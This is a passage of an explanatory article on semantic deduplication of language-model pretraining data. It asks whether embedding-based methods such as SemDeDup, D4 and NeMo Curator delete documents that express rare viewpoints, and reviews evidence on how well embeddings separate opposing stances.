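# Preserving minority viewpoints when pretraining data is semantically deduplicated

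## What is semantic deduplication, and what is a minority viewpoint?

Semantic deduplication is a step in preparing text for training language models. A program estimates how similar documents are in meaning and deletes those that are very similar to another, even if the two share few words. Developers use it to remove repetitive web pages that simpler methods miss. Because the program tends to rate texts on the same subject as similar, it could also remove an opinion that only a few documents express.

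### How web pages become a corpus

A corpus is the collection of documents a developer uses to pretrain a model, that is, to train it to predict text before any later tuning. The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives one of the fullest public accounts of how that material is processed. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. It removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were very short or very long, and pages full of symbols or internal repetition, then used a language detector to keep only those in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, which three passes of deduplication reduced to 9.7 billion.

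A classifier then gave each remaining page a quality score. A quality filter is any rule or classifier that keeps or drops a document based on its own features rather than its similarity to other documents. The Olmo team sorted the pages into 24 topics, including politics, with 20 quality tiers in each, and decided how much text to draw from each of the 480 groups, a step developers call mixing. Mixing can repeat text as well as delete it. In one example the team gives, the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times.

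Most pipelines deduplicate late, but *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, puts deduplication before filtering. Later steps can also remove pages. Of the roughly 9.7 billion web pages in Olmo's deduplicated pool, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix. An opinion missing from the finished corpus could have been lost at any of these stages, so attributing the loss to deduplication requires counts from just before and just after it.

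### Why developers delete copies

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made the standard case for deduplication in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a widely used corpus of web text. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions, then generated text from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.9% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's output belonged to long passages copied verbatim from the training data. Removing near-duplicates from the corpus reduced this to 0.19%.

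Memorised text is a problem partly because it can include private or copyrighted material, a risk that Ai2's *Data Deduplication Resources for Foundation Models* lists first among its reasons for removing copies. Repetition also wastes computation. Lee and colleagues' deduplicated corpora were up to 19% smaller, and models trained on them predicted new text at least as well as models trained on the originals. Copies also leak into tests. In C4, 4.6% of the evaluation documents had a near-copy in the training portion, and in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, 14.4% did. This overlap inflates the scores of models that have memorised their training data.

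More recent developers also want control over repetition. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes this control as the most important benefit of deduplication. Once each document appears only once, the developer can choose what to repeat instead of inheriting the source's proportions. This can help or hurt the representation of opinions, because deduplication erases the number of copies of each article, a crude record of how often people or machines reposted it. The Olmo team knowingly accepted a similar loss, since it considered the number of copies a weak sign of quality.

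The gains from deduplication also varied a good deal by language when the FineWeb2 team trained models in several languages on text from before and after deduplication. The size of the gain had no visible relation to how much text a language has. This experiment measured performance, so it doesn't show how deduplication affects viewpoints.

### From identical text to similar meaning

Exact duplicates match character for character, like a press release that two sites post unchanged. To remove them, a program turns each document into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and keeps one document per hash. This step alone cut Olmo's web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion.

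A near-duplicate shares most of its wording with another document. Lee and colleagues give the example of two airline pages with the same sales prose but different airports, months and numbers of weekly flights. Programs find such pairs by comparing short sequences of words. For example, "the council should ban cars from the old town" contains seven three-word sequences, starting with "the council should" and "council should ban". "The council should ban cars from the city centre" also contains seven. Together the sentences contain nine different sequences, five of which appear in both. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the total number of different sequences, which is 5/9, or about 0.56.

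Computing Jaccard similarity for every pair of documents in a large corpus takes too long. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing all pairs among 3 million pages took five days. MinHash, the usual shortcut, took two hours on the same pages and found 92% of the near-duplicates. It runs a set of hash functions over a document's word sequences and keeps the smallest result from each, producing a list called the document's signature. The probability that two documents match on a given entry equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matching entries estimates their overlap. The program groups documents whose signatures partly match into buckets, compares documents only within a bucket, and deletes a document when its overlap with another passes a cutoff, commonly 0.7.

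MinHash does not detect what a text argues. If a campaign circulates a 500-word form letter and its opponents reuse it with a single "support" changed to "oppose", the two letters overlap at about 0.99, and MinHash would keep only one of them. Semantic methods are therefore not the only ones that miss differences in stance, the side a text takes on a claim.

MinHash cannot catch paraphrases. "Historic centres are no place for traffic, and councillors ought to keep it out" means much the same as the sentence about the old town, but the two share no three-word sequence, so they score zero. Semantic deduplication uses embeddings to handle such pairs. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model assigns to a text. Texts the model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together.

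Each list can be thought of as an arrow from a shared starting point. Cosine similarity measures how close two arrows are by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. If each text had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 0.96, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, 24, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, 5 times 5. The developer picks a threshold distance, often written epsilon, and documents within that distance of each other count as duplicates. An epsilon of 0.07 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.93, or an angle of up to about 22 degrees. The best-known method, SemDeDup (Abbas et al., 2023), saves time by grouping the embeddings first and comparing only within groups.

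A semantic duplicate is any document whose embedding falls inside the threshold, whether or not it repeats the other one. In *CuraWeb*, which describes an English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge how often a close pair of embeddings was a false match. Among pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% were false matches, and between 0.90 and 0.92, 85% were. The judge was itself a model, and the pairs were general web documents rather than opinions. The rates also depend on the embedding model, so a threshold that suits one may be far too loose for another. Even so, the rates are high enough to show that a text labeled a semantic duplicate is not necessarily redundant.

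### How common is the semantic step?

Most published pipelines deduplicate only by wording. Bore and colleagues call wording-based matching the dominant technique for cleaning text corpora, and treat semantic deduplication as a separate, complementary task. *Olmo 3* and *K2-V2* both use wording-based deduplication. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also does, running MinHash over tens of billions of documents and then removing repeated passages, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines hashing, MinHash and a count of the edits that separate two texts. Engineers are still improving these tools. Besides FOLD, work from 2026 includes *PUFFER* (2026), for corpora that keep growing, and *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for repeated passages inside documents.

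One reason is the computation required. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes model-based matching as more flexible but potentially very compute-intensive, because a model has to process every document before any comparison starts. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, tested SemDeDup in a large comparison of curation methods, training otherwise identical models on differently curated text. The model scored 27.1 on a set of 22 tasks with SemDeDup and 27.5 without it. It scored 30.2 with a simple quality classifier, which they adopted instead. SemDeDup's 0.4-point deficit is weak evidence of harm, because they could not explore how much scores vary between training runs, but it gave them no reason to spend computation on the step.

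Since 2025 several developers have decided otherwise, mostly for the narrow purpose of removing machine-generated template pages. *GLM-4.5* (2025), which describes a 355-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports finding many such pages in its web data. The quality classifier rated them highly and MinHash could not remove them, so the developers added SemDeDup. The model's successor, *GLM-5* (2026), builds on the same data pipeline. CuraWeb had similar targets: tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions, salary calculators for each state, and reference sheets of colour codes. Some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages.

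In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) also used the semantic step to find the near-duplicates that other developers find with MinHash. They removed exact copies and then compared embeddings directly, with a cutoff of 0.92. Together, the two steps deleted 11.6% of the tokens in their pool, most of it overlap between collections drawn from Common Crawl. Developers have also applied semantic deduplication to small specialist corpora, such as the manufacturing text in *ManufactuBERT* (2025).

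CuraWeb shows most clearly what semantic deduplication does at scale. MinHash, which matches documents by wording, reduced 23.29 billion documents to 7.97 billion. The semantic pass then removed about one in five of those, leaving 6.42 billion. Models trained without the semantic pass scored lower, contrary to the DataComp-LM result. The pass hardly changed how evenly the corpus covered 26 broad themes. Li and colleagues at Meituan measured this spread as entropy, which went from 4.427 to 4.417 bits. This is reassuring only about topics, because a corpus could keep its full share of pages on law and government while losing every page on one side of a dispute.

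It is impossible to count how many models in use were trained on semantically deduplicated data. Li and colleagues observe in their DataComp-LM paper that developers are publishing fewer details of their training sets, and that even the documentation for open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma describes the data coarsely or not at all. Developers of closed models disclose little. Judging by public documentation, semantic deduplication is an established option that a growing minority of pipelines use, but it is not yet a standard part of pretraining.

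### Two meanings of "minority viewpoint"

A viewpoint is a position on a question together with the reasons for it, so it is narrower than a stance, which is the position alone. Suppose one resident opposes a ban on cars because shops would lose customers, and another opposes it because disabled neighbours depend on driving. They share a stance but hold different viewpoints. If a program deleted every text with the second argument, that viewpoint would be lost, but the number of opponents would still look normal.

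In semantic deduplication, a minority viewpoint is one that few documents in the corpus express, because the program processes only documents. In politics and everyday speech, the phrase more often means a view held by a minority group of people, such as a religious community or the speakers of a small language. A viewpoint can fit both definitions, but it doesn't have to.

A view that is common in a population can be rare on the web, because the people who hold it seldom publish there. Lee and colleagues write in their paper's ethics note that the usual ways of collecting text favour English speakers who publish in established forums, and under-represent people who speak other languages or communicate mostly outside the public web. Conversely, a few prolific authors, or a bot, can make a fringe opinion plentiful. Syndication can do the same. One newspaper column on two hundred sites counts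 as two hundred documents before deduplication and as one or a handful afterwards, so whether a viewpoint is rare in the corpus depends on when one counts.

Text about a group doesn't necessarily express the group's opinions. A page may mention a minority to argue against it, and a member of that minority may write about housing policy without mentioning their identity. An audit that counts group names before and after a curation step measures only mentions. To measure a viewpoint's survival rate, the share of its documents that remain after the step, someone has to identify what each document argues.

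Lee and colleagues, whose research made deduplication routine, state that they address the over-representation of some kinds of text but not the under-representation of others. They also did not focus on what kind of text their methods removed. Their evidence on memorisation and efficiency is strong, but it does not show whether the deleted documents included the last copies of someone's argument.

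## How does the algorithm choose which documents to delete?

Semantic deduplication deletes a document when another document is within the similarity threshold and ranks higher. The developer chooses both the threshold and the ranking, usually to reach a certain corpus size or improve the model's scores. Both choices affect which opinions remain, even though the developer doesn't consider opinions when making them.

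### SemDeDup, step by step

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that *GLM-4.5* and *ManufactuBERT* later used. Most of its experiments concern images, but the steps are the same for text.

The algorithm first computes an embedding for each document. For text, Abbas and colleagues ran each document through a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, an open language model from Meta, and used the last layer's output at the document's final token as the embedding.

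The program then sorts the embeddings into clusters with k-means. It places k points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the points stop moving. Each final point is the centre of a cluster. Abbas and colleagues used 11,000 clusters for text from C4.

Comparing every pair of n documents takes on the order of n² comparisons, while comparing only within k equal clusters takes about n²/k. For a collection of 440 million images, clustering reduced the count from 190 quadrillion comparisons to under 5 trillion, but two near-identical items in different clusters both survive. Abbas and colleagues estimated that the program found about 95% of the duplicate images when the threshold was set to keep 63% of the collection.

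Within each cluster, the program ranks the documents by their distance from the centre, farthest first. It deletes a document if its cosine similarity to any document ranked above it is more than 1 minus epsilon. The program always keeps the top-ranked document, and among a group of close matches it keeps the one least similar to the cluster's centre.

Abbas and colleagues chose epsilon to reach a target dataset size, not by judging when two texts mean the same thing. They tried two values on a tenth of the clusters and interpolated between the results to find the value that would give that size. A developer who follows this method and wants a smaller corpus therefore ends up with a looser definition of a duplicate, so two essays that count as different in one corpus can count as the same in a smaller one.

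Raising epsilon also changes what kind of material the program deletes. Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph, from "semantically redundant" items, such as photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks. The program deletes mostly semantic duplicates at low values of epsilon, and increasingly deletes semantically redundant items at higher values. In text, two columns by different writers against the same car ban might be semantically redundant. The second column may add little to what a model learns about English, but it could be the only document that gives a particular reason for opposing the ban.

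### What the text experiment measured

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on C4 by training small language models on the pruned text and measuring their perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. A 125-million-parameter model trained for one pass on the 80% of documents that the method kept had an average perplexity of 49.0 on a varied set of validation texts. A model trained on all the documents scored 47.1, and one trained on a random 80% scored 50.7, so semantic deletion hurt performance, but less than random deletion did.

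Models trained for longer on the pruned corpus, repeating its text, matched the perplexity of a single pass through the full corpus with 10 to 15% less computation. Heavier pruning saved more, while keeping 80% of the text saved only about 5% on one test set. With just 4% of the documents deleted, SemDeDup performed about as well as the wording-based method of Lee and colleagues.

Abbas and colleagues printed samples from two clusters to show what the program removed. One contained placeholder pages that differed only in a person's name. Keeping 90% of the corpus was enough to thin these out. The other contained advertisements for Nike shoes, which shared a subject and a purpose but not always a template. Many of these remained at 90%, but the program removed most of them when it kept only 20% of the corpus.

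Few people would miss either kind of page, but the shoe advertisements show that an aggressive threshold can delete texts that merely cover the same subject, as opposing contributions to a debate also do. Abbas and colleagues chose the clusters as illustrations and did not count opinion pieces, so their experiment does not measure how often texts expressing a given viewpoint survive.

### Discarding the most typical documents

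*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of deletion. The starting set of about 600 million Common Crawl pages had already been deduplicated with MinHash, but it still contained dense clusters of pages generated from templates: census summaries of Indian villages, records of suspended Californian companies, and hotel booking pages. K-means places centres in these clusters that it could otherwise place among more varied text.

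D4 therefore runs SemDeDup, clusters the remaining documents again, and then applies prototype pruning, a technique from research on image classification. Prototype pruning first discards the documents closest to their nearest cluster centre, which are the most typical ones. It can discard a document that has no close match. In the main configuration, SemDeDup kept 75% of the documents and prototype pruning kept a third of those, leaving 25% of the original pool. Tirumala and colleagues stopped SemDeDup at 75% because stricter settings generally removed documents other than templates and semantic duplicates.

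The D4 experiments compared models trained on equal amounts of text, with D4 selecting its text from a pool four times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text needed about 20% fewer training steps to reach the final perplexity of an ordinary model. Its average accuracy on 16 language tasks was up to 2% higher. Training took 4,300 fewer GPU hours, but computing the embeddings took 888.

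The averages combine opposite effects on different kinds of text. As Tirumala and colleagues selected training data more strictly, their models became worse at predicting pages from general web crawls, including C4, and better at predicting collections such as books, Wikipedia articles, film subtitles and Reddit posts. They attributed the decline on web pages to how close the validation pages' embeddings lay to those of training pages, often in the crowded regions around cluster centres that D4 thins out. The C4 pages closest to training pages had been the easiest to predict, and predictions for them worsened most.

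Tirumala and colleagues conclude that perplexity on web pages is a poor guide to a model's quality, since models that did worse on it tended to do slightly better on tasks. This is reasonable if the aim is task accuracy. For an audit of viewpoints, it matters more that a curation step can raise a model's average score while making it measurably worse at predicting one kind of writing. That kind was ordinary web text here, and the experiment did not examine opinions.

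### Could the method favour outliers?

Both SemDeDup's ranking and prototype pruning favour documents far from a cluster's centre, which could protect a rare viewpoint. Suppose a cluster contains many articles in favour of banning cars from an old town and one against. The centre will lie among the supporters' articles. If one supporter's article lies 5 degrees from the centre and the opponent's lies 20 degrees away in the same direction, the two are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. With an epsilon of 0.07, they count as duplicates. SemDeDup keeps the opponent's article because it is farther from the centre, and deletes the supporter's.

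This protection depends on the embedding placing the opponent's article farther from the centre because of what it argues. The next section examines whether embeddings capture stance that well. A document can also be far from the centre because it is garbled, unusually formatted or about two subjects at once, and selecting by distance favours these documents equally.

A viewpoint can also be rare in the corpus without being far from a cluster's centre. D4's 11,000 clusters held about 55,000 documents each on average, so a viewpoint found in 200 documents will usually share a cluster with much other text. If those 200 documents are scattered around the cluster's edge, they are relatively unlikely to be deleted. But a small community whose members repeat the same arguments in the same vocabulary may produce documents similar enough to form a cluster of their own. SemDeDup would then delete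 some of them as near-duplicates, and prototype pruning would remove the clearest and most typical statements first. An organised minority could therefore lose a larger share of its documents than an isolated dissenter would. Neither paper tests this, and the outcome would depend on how many clusters the developer chose.

### Which duplicate stays

NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's software for preparing training data, includes a version of SemDeDup that lets developers reverse the ranking with one setting. An older NVIDIA reference page, *modules.semantic_dedup.semanticclusterleveldedup*, defines the three options. "Hard" ranks the documents farthest from the centre first, as SemDeDup does. "Easy" ranks the most representative documents first, and "random" ignores the centre. NVIDIA's current guide, *Semantic Deduplication*, lists "hard" as the default.

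In the old-town example, "easy" would delete the opponent's article and keep the supporter's. Under "random", a document survives only if it is randomly ranked above every document within the threshold. A document with m such neighbours has a 1/(m + 1) chance of surviving, so one dissenting article within the threshold of nine mainstream articles would have a one-in-ten chance. If all ten articles match one another, exactly one survives, and each is equally likely to be the one.

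The evidence that it doesn't matter which of several similar items is kept comes entirely from images. Abbas and colleagues trained three image models on a collection pruned to 40% of its size, keeping the images least like their cluster's centre, random images or those most like the centre. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, was 66.9%, 66.9% and 66.7% respectively. This gives little reassurance about opinions, because the choice between two similar documents can decide which side remains, whereas object recognition hardly depends on which of two similar photographs of a dog is kept. FairDeDup, a later variant, changes the selection rule to protect social groups in image data.

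Pipelines that compare wording also have to choose which document to keep, and they use different criteria. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recently crawled document from each group of near-duplicates. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes deleting the lower-ranked document of a pair, based on source priority and document quality. If a campaign letter and a hostile rewrite of it count as near-duplicates, Olmo's rule keeps whichever the crawler fetched last, and Beam's may keep whichever appeared on the preferred site. Preferring certain sources could disadvantage people who publish on minor ones, even when the deduplication program has no rule about opinions.

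### Thresholds in current use

NVIDIA sets epsilon to 0.01 by default, so documents count as duplicates only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.99, which means an angle of at most about 8 degrees between their embeddings. The quick-start example in NVIDIA's guide uses 0.07, which allows about 22 degrees. NVIDIA describes higher values as more aggressive and advises users to experiment, balancing the reduction in data against the diversity of what remains. Users can also run the comparisons without deleting anything and check the distribution of similarities before choosing a value. That distribution would show how many pairs would count as duplicates at each threshold, but not whether the two documents in a pair agree.

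Li and colleagues at Meituan tested four embedding models for CuraWeb and chose embeddinggemma-300m, which is also NeMo Curator's default. The false-match rates they reported are therefore a rough guide to NVIDIA's settings. Between 0.92 and 0.94, the range that contains the quick-start cutoff, 71.6% of matches were false. A developer who uses the example cutoff on similar web text should expect many of the pairs near it to be different documents.

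NVIDIA's idea of redundancy is also broad. *Deduplication Concepts*, its overview of the software, recommends semantic deduplication for content with "similar meaning but different expression". It lists news clips covering the same events among the uses for which NVIDIA considers video deduplication particularly effective. A developer who wants varied footage may not need a second clip of a press conference, but someone studying viewpoints would want to keep two broadcasters' accounts of the same event. Although this example concerns video, the software applies the same procedure to text.

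*ManufactuBERT* used a much looser threshold to build a corpus of manufacturing text. Armingaud and Besançon set the distance to 0.15, so documents count as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.85, an angle of up to 32 degrees. Together with a MinHash pass, this cut the corpus from about 21 million documents to 4.5 million. They don't report how much each step removed. The model trained on the smaller corpus scored slightly higher on average in tests of recognising technical terms, 82.6 against 82.5, and needed a third less training time.

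Distances of 0.15 and 0.01 are not directly comparable, because Armingaud and Besançon used a different embedding model, the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Even so, the range of published settings shows that developers have no common standard for when two texts are the same. A threshold that works for descriptions of industrial processes could work poorly for a corpus that includes politics.

The embedding model also determines which parts of a document affect its similarity to others. Tirumala and colleagues found that OPT's embeddings grouped documents with similar endings, such as a shared email address or sales phrase. Two opposing columns that end with the same newspaper's contact details might therefore look more alike than they are. The team also tried sentence-embedding models, including one related to the model used in ManufactuBERT, that processed only the first few hundred tokens of each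 document. With these models, D4 deleted a disproportionate number of long documents. The team suspected that the models were grouping texts with similar introductions but different bodies. An essay that opens with a fair summary of the opposing case would be vulnerable to this. Tirumala and colleagues also tried averaging the embeddings of successive chunks, as Armingaud and Besançon did, but this did not solve the problem.

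### How deletions can chain

NeMo Curator can delete a document because it resembles another document that the program also deletes. According to NVIDIA's guide, a higher-ranked document still counts in comparisons even if the program later marks it for removal. The pseudocode that Abbas and colleagues published for SemDeDup works the same way.

Suppose documents A, B and C lie at 0, 20 and 40 degrees and rank in that order, and epsilon is 0.07, which makes the similarity cutoff 0.93. A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the program deletes B. B and C have the same similarity, so it deletes C too, leaving only A. C's similarity to A is 0.77, so C would have stayed if B had not been in the corpus.

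A might argue for a full ban on cars, B for a ban at weekends and C for no ban. If the embedding model places them in that order, B connects A to C, and the algorithm keeps only A, the call for a full ban. It would also delete a fourth document at 60 degrees and a fifth at 80, although the fifth has a similarity of just 0.17 to A. A continuous spectrum of opinion could therefore lose more of its range than a debate between two separate camps.

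The result depends on the ranking. If A and C both rank above B, the algorithm removes only B, the compromise. If B ranks first, only B remains. Of the six possible orders, four leave a single document and two leave both A and C. With the "easy" setting and a cluster centre near A, the order is A, B, C. Only A survives, so nothing similar to C, the position farthest from the mainstream, remains. With "hard" and the same centre, the order reverses and only C survives.

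Tighter thresholds make chains harder to form. At NVIDIA's default of 0.01, each link can span only about 8 degrees, so a chain from A to C would need at least four documents in between. At ManufactuBERT's threshold of 0.15, one is enough. Chains also can't cross cluster boundaries, because the program only compares documents within a cluster. Abbas and colleagues do not report how often chains occur in real text, so the example shows only that this failure is possible.

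Other implementations may compare each document only with those already kept. Such a program would delete B, compare C with A alone, and keep C. Every deleted document would then be within the threshold of at least one kept document, which the published SemDeDup pseudocode doesn't guarantee. Armingaud and Besançon wrote their own version for ManufactuBERT, but their description leaves unclear which rule it follows.

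Li and colleagues changed the rule in another way because they worried that a single close match was too weak a reason to delete specialist documents. In CuraWeb, each close match adds penalty points, from 2 for a similarity just above 0.90 to 8 for one of 0.99 or more. A document is deleted only when its total passes 10, so one match is never enough. This lowered the rate of false matches from 37.5% to 28.0% in the highest band and from 71.6% to 34.5% between 0.92 and 0.94. The change should help a document with one accidental lookalike, but a dissenting article in a crowded debate could still be deleted, since four mainstream articles at a similarity of 0.93 would together add 12 points.

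## Can text embeddings tell opposing opinions apart?

Text embeddings partly reflect which side a text takes, but they usually depend far more on its subject and wording. In tests on single sentences, a sentence often lies closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and close enough to count as a duplicate at several thresholds developers use. Deduplication programs compare whole documents, for which there is much less evidence.

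### Why topic comes before stance

Developers train most embedding models for search. The usual method, contrastive learning, takes a query, a document that answers it and a batch of other documents, and trains the model to move the query's embedding towards the right document's and away from the rest. If the other documents are about different subjects, the model can pick out the right one by subject alone. Someone who searches for "old town car ban" probably wants articles on both sides, so a good search model should give those articles similar embeddings.

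In the ArguAna benchmark, the correct search result for an argument is its counterargument. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) report in *MOLDCAST* that plain cosine similarity scored 0.657 on this benchmark, using an embedding model with no special training in finding disagreement. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the correct result is ranked nearer the top.

Tests of similarity also emphasise topic. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) points out that the standard scale for rating sentence pairs runs from 0 for "different topics" to 1 for full equivalence, with no place for negation. Making a model more sensitive to negation can make it worse at search. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) retrained a popular embedding model on negated sentences, and its average retrieval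 score fell from 43.1 to 36.1.

Even if an embedding captured stance perfectly, deduplication could still treat opposing opinions as duplicates. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows why by splitting an embedding into the property a researcher wants to measure and everything else, such as topic, style and length. Cosine similarity compares the whole embedding, so the larger part dominates the score.

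Suppose the part of an embedding that encodes stance has length 1 and the rest has length 6. Two articles that take opposite stances but match in everything else have a similarity of (36 − 1)/(36 + 1), or 0.95, so a cutoff of 0.93 marks them as duplicates. Two articles on the same side whose remaining parts are 25 degrees apart, because the writers chose different examples, have a similarity of (36 × 0.906 + 1)/37, or 0.91, so the program keeps both. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the example shows that an embedding can encode stance and still give it too little weight to keep opposing articles from being marked as duplicates.

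### Sentences and their negations

Cao measured the problem in ten open embedding models, eight recent general-purpose ones and two older ones, using pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity. Cao rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and sorted the pairs into five bands by rating. Cao then used software from Anschütz and colleagues to negate the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white", and checked whether the first sentence's embedding was closer to that of its negation or that of its original partner.

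For pairs rated between 0 and 0.2, the negation was closer to the first sentence than its partner was in 99.27% of cases. These partners had little in common with the first sentence, and many people would also say that "The horse is not white" is closer to "The horse is white" than a sentence about something else is, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, which are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, the figure was 51.57%.

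The 0.8 to 1 band is the most informative because the partner there is close to a true paraphrase. Even so, the negation was closer than the partner in 22.75% of cases, averaged over the eight recent models. The error rate ranged from about 16% for the best model to about 27% for the worst.

The choice of model mattered more in a harder test that combined negation with antonyms. Each model had to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so random guessing would score 33%. The two older models averaged 33% and the eight recent ones averaged 59%. A much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 82%, but another of similar size scored 59%, so size alone doesn't ensure a high score.

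### The same sentences at real thresholds

A deduplication program applies a similarity cutoff rather than checking which of two sentences is closer to the original. One of Cao's examples can be used to compare the two tests. The original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and the paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96. A third sentence negates the original.

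Across nine models, the original's similarity was 0.93 to 0.97 with its negation and 0.82 to 0.95 with its paraphrase. The table applies published cutoffs to these scores, including 0.95, which Li and colleagues at Meituan describe as typical of semantic deduplication. Cao rounds to two decimals, so the table marks a score equal to the cutoff as "on the line".

| Similarity cutoff | Where it comes from | Models that merge the sentence with its negation | Models that merge it with the paraphrase |
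|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | *ManufactuBERT* | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 0.92 | MobileLLM-R2 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| 0.93 | NVIDIA's quick-start example | 8, with 1 on the line | 2, with 1 on the line |
| 0.95 | Typical value, according to the Meituan team | 3, with 3 on the line | 0, with 1 on the line |
| 0.99 | NVIDIA's default | 0 | 0 |

At cutoffs from 0.92 to 0.95, most of these models would be more likely to merge the contradiction than the restatement, which is the opposite of what a developer wants. At NVIDIA's default of 0.99, the program would keep all three sentences, so the stricter threshold protects this negation but also fails to remove the paraphrase.

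This example is only one set of three sentences, and the pipelines in the table used other embedding models, which may give higher or lower similarity scores. Models in the E5 family, for example, gave scores of 0.6 to 1 even to the pairs that people rated least alike.

### Do the scores reflect wording or meaning?

Negating a sentence usually changes one word, while paraphrasing it changes most of them, so Cao's comparison mixes a difference in meaning with a difference in wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two. In Frias's test material, word overlap with the original (Jaccard similarity) was about 72% for a natural reversal and about 6% for a full restatement.

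Frias built 80 pairs of short texts in which agreeing and opposing versions had equal word overlap. Frias measured the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair would get a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen opposing pair, so guessing gives 0.5. When the opposing pairs shared many words and the agreeing pairs shared few, as in ordinary writing, the probability was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning no agreeing pair scored higher than any opposing pair. With overlap balanced, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. For the two best models, it was 0.79 to 0.90 when reversals were compared with paraphrases that shared equally many words.

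Banerjee and Usbeck found something similar with Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual correction. They paraphrased one version by translating it into German and back, keeping its names and numbers. The paraphrase was closer to the contradicting version than to its source in only 1.2% of 3,932 cases. Most of the corrections changed a number or a name, and only 1% added or removed a negation, so this is evidence about facts more than opinions.

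Embeddings can therefore represent some disagreement, but deduplication with a single similarity cutoff can't make good use of it. In Frias's tests, the best cutoff for texts with high word overlap differed from the best one for texts with low overlap by a median of 0.26. Frias also tested a redundancy filter from LangChain, a popular software library, at its default cutoff of 0.95. Depending on the embedding model, it dropped the disagreeing text 20 to 90% of the time. The samples were small, with ten pairs for each combination of agreement and overlap, and a language model wrote them in the style of software and clinical instructions. The tests show that this failure is easy to produce, but they don't measure how often it happens on web text.

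Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested which changes of meaning cause the most trouble. Their software turns a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, alters one element and writes a new sentence from the result. They then counted how often the altered sentence lay at least as close to the original as a genuine paraphrase did. Across 29 embedding models, the figures were:

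- 30.96% when the software replaced a word with its antonym;
- 29.17% when it added or removed a negation;
- 20.84% when it swapped two roles, such as who bites whom;
- 10.33% when it removed a detail;
- 8.69% when it replaced a word with a broader term.

The three largest figures are for the changes most likely to reverse an opinion. Replacing a word with its antonym turns "raise rents" into "lower rents", and swapping the nouns in "landlords exploit tenants" makes it a different complaint. Wording also mattered, as the widely used model bge-base scored 0.95 on a collection whose paraphrases kept most of the original words and 0.69 on one with freer paraphrases.

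Changes of degree can be just as hard to detect. In one of Frias's test sets, every instruction softened from something like "must" to "should" was closer to the original than every faithful rewrite was. If some people want a measure to be compulsory and others want it to be recommended, the program could therefore treat their views as almost unanimous.

### Asking for one side of an argument

Negated sentences are an artificial test, since people who disagree rarely copy each other's words. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) used a test closer to real debate. Each model received a claim with an instruction such as "Find arguments supporting" and had to retrieve arguments that were on the topic and on the requested side.

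Before tuning, the strongest of the three models tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, had a stance error of 39.7%, the share of retrieved arguments that addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. If arguments for and against were equally common, a model that retrieved arguments on the right topic regardless of the instruction would have an error of about 50%, so the instruction affected Qwen3's results only a little. On a separate set of arguments, its error was 33.5%.

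To find the cause, Sparacino and colleagues deleted one word of the query at a time and measured how much the similarity changed. About 75% of the total change came from words in the claim and the rest from words in the instruction. They also tried a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and a candidate argument together instead of comparing two separate embeddings. It reduced the error only from 39.7% to 38.5%, so double-checking each match with an off-the-shelf reranker would probably do little to protect minority viewpoints.

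These weaknesses can be avoided. Retraining on arguments from both sides cut Qwen3's error to 2% on the first set, and an older stance-detection system, *TATA* (2023), used separate embeddings for topic and stance. But deduplication pipelines usually use general-purpose embeddings, and they give the embedding model no instruction about stance.

Unlike deduplication, the experiment compares a short query with an argument rather than two arguments with each other. A model could fail to account for the word "supporting" in a query and still give two opposing essays very different embeddings because the essays discuss different things.

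### From sentences to documents

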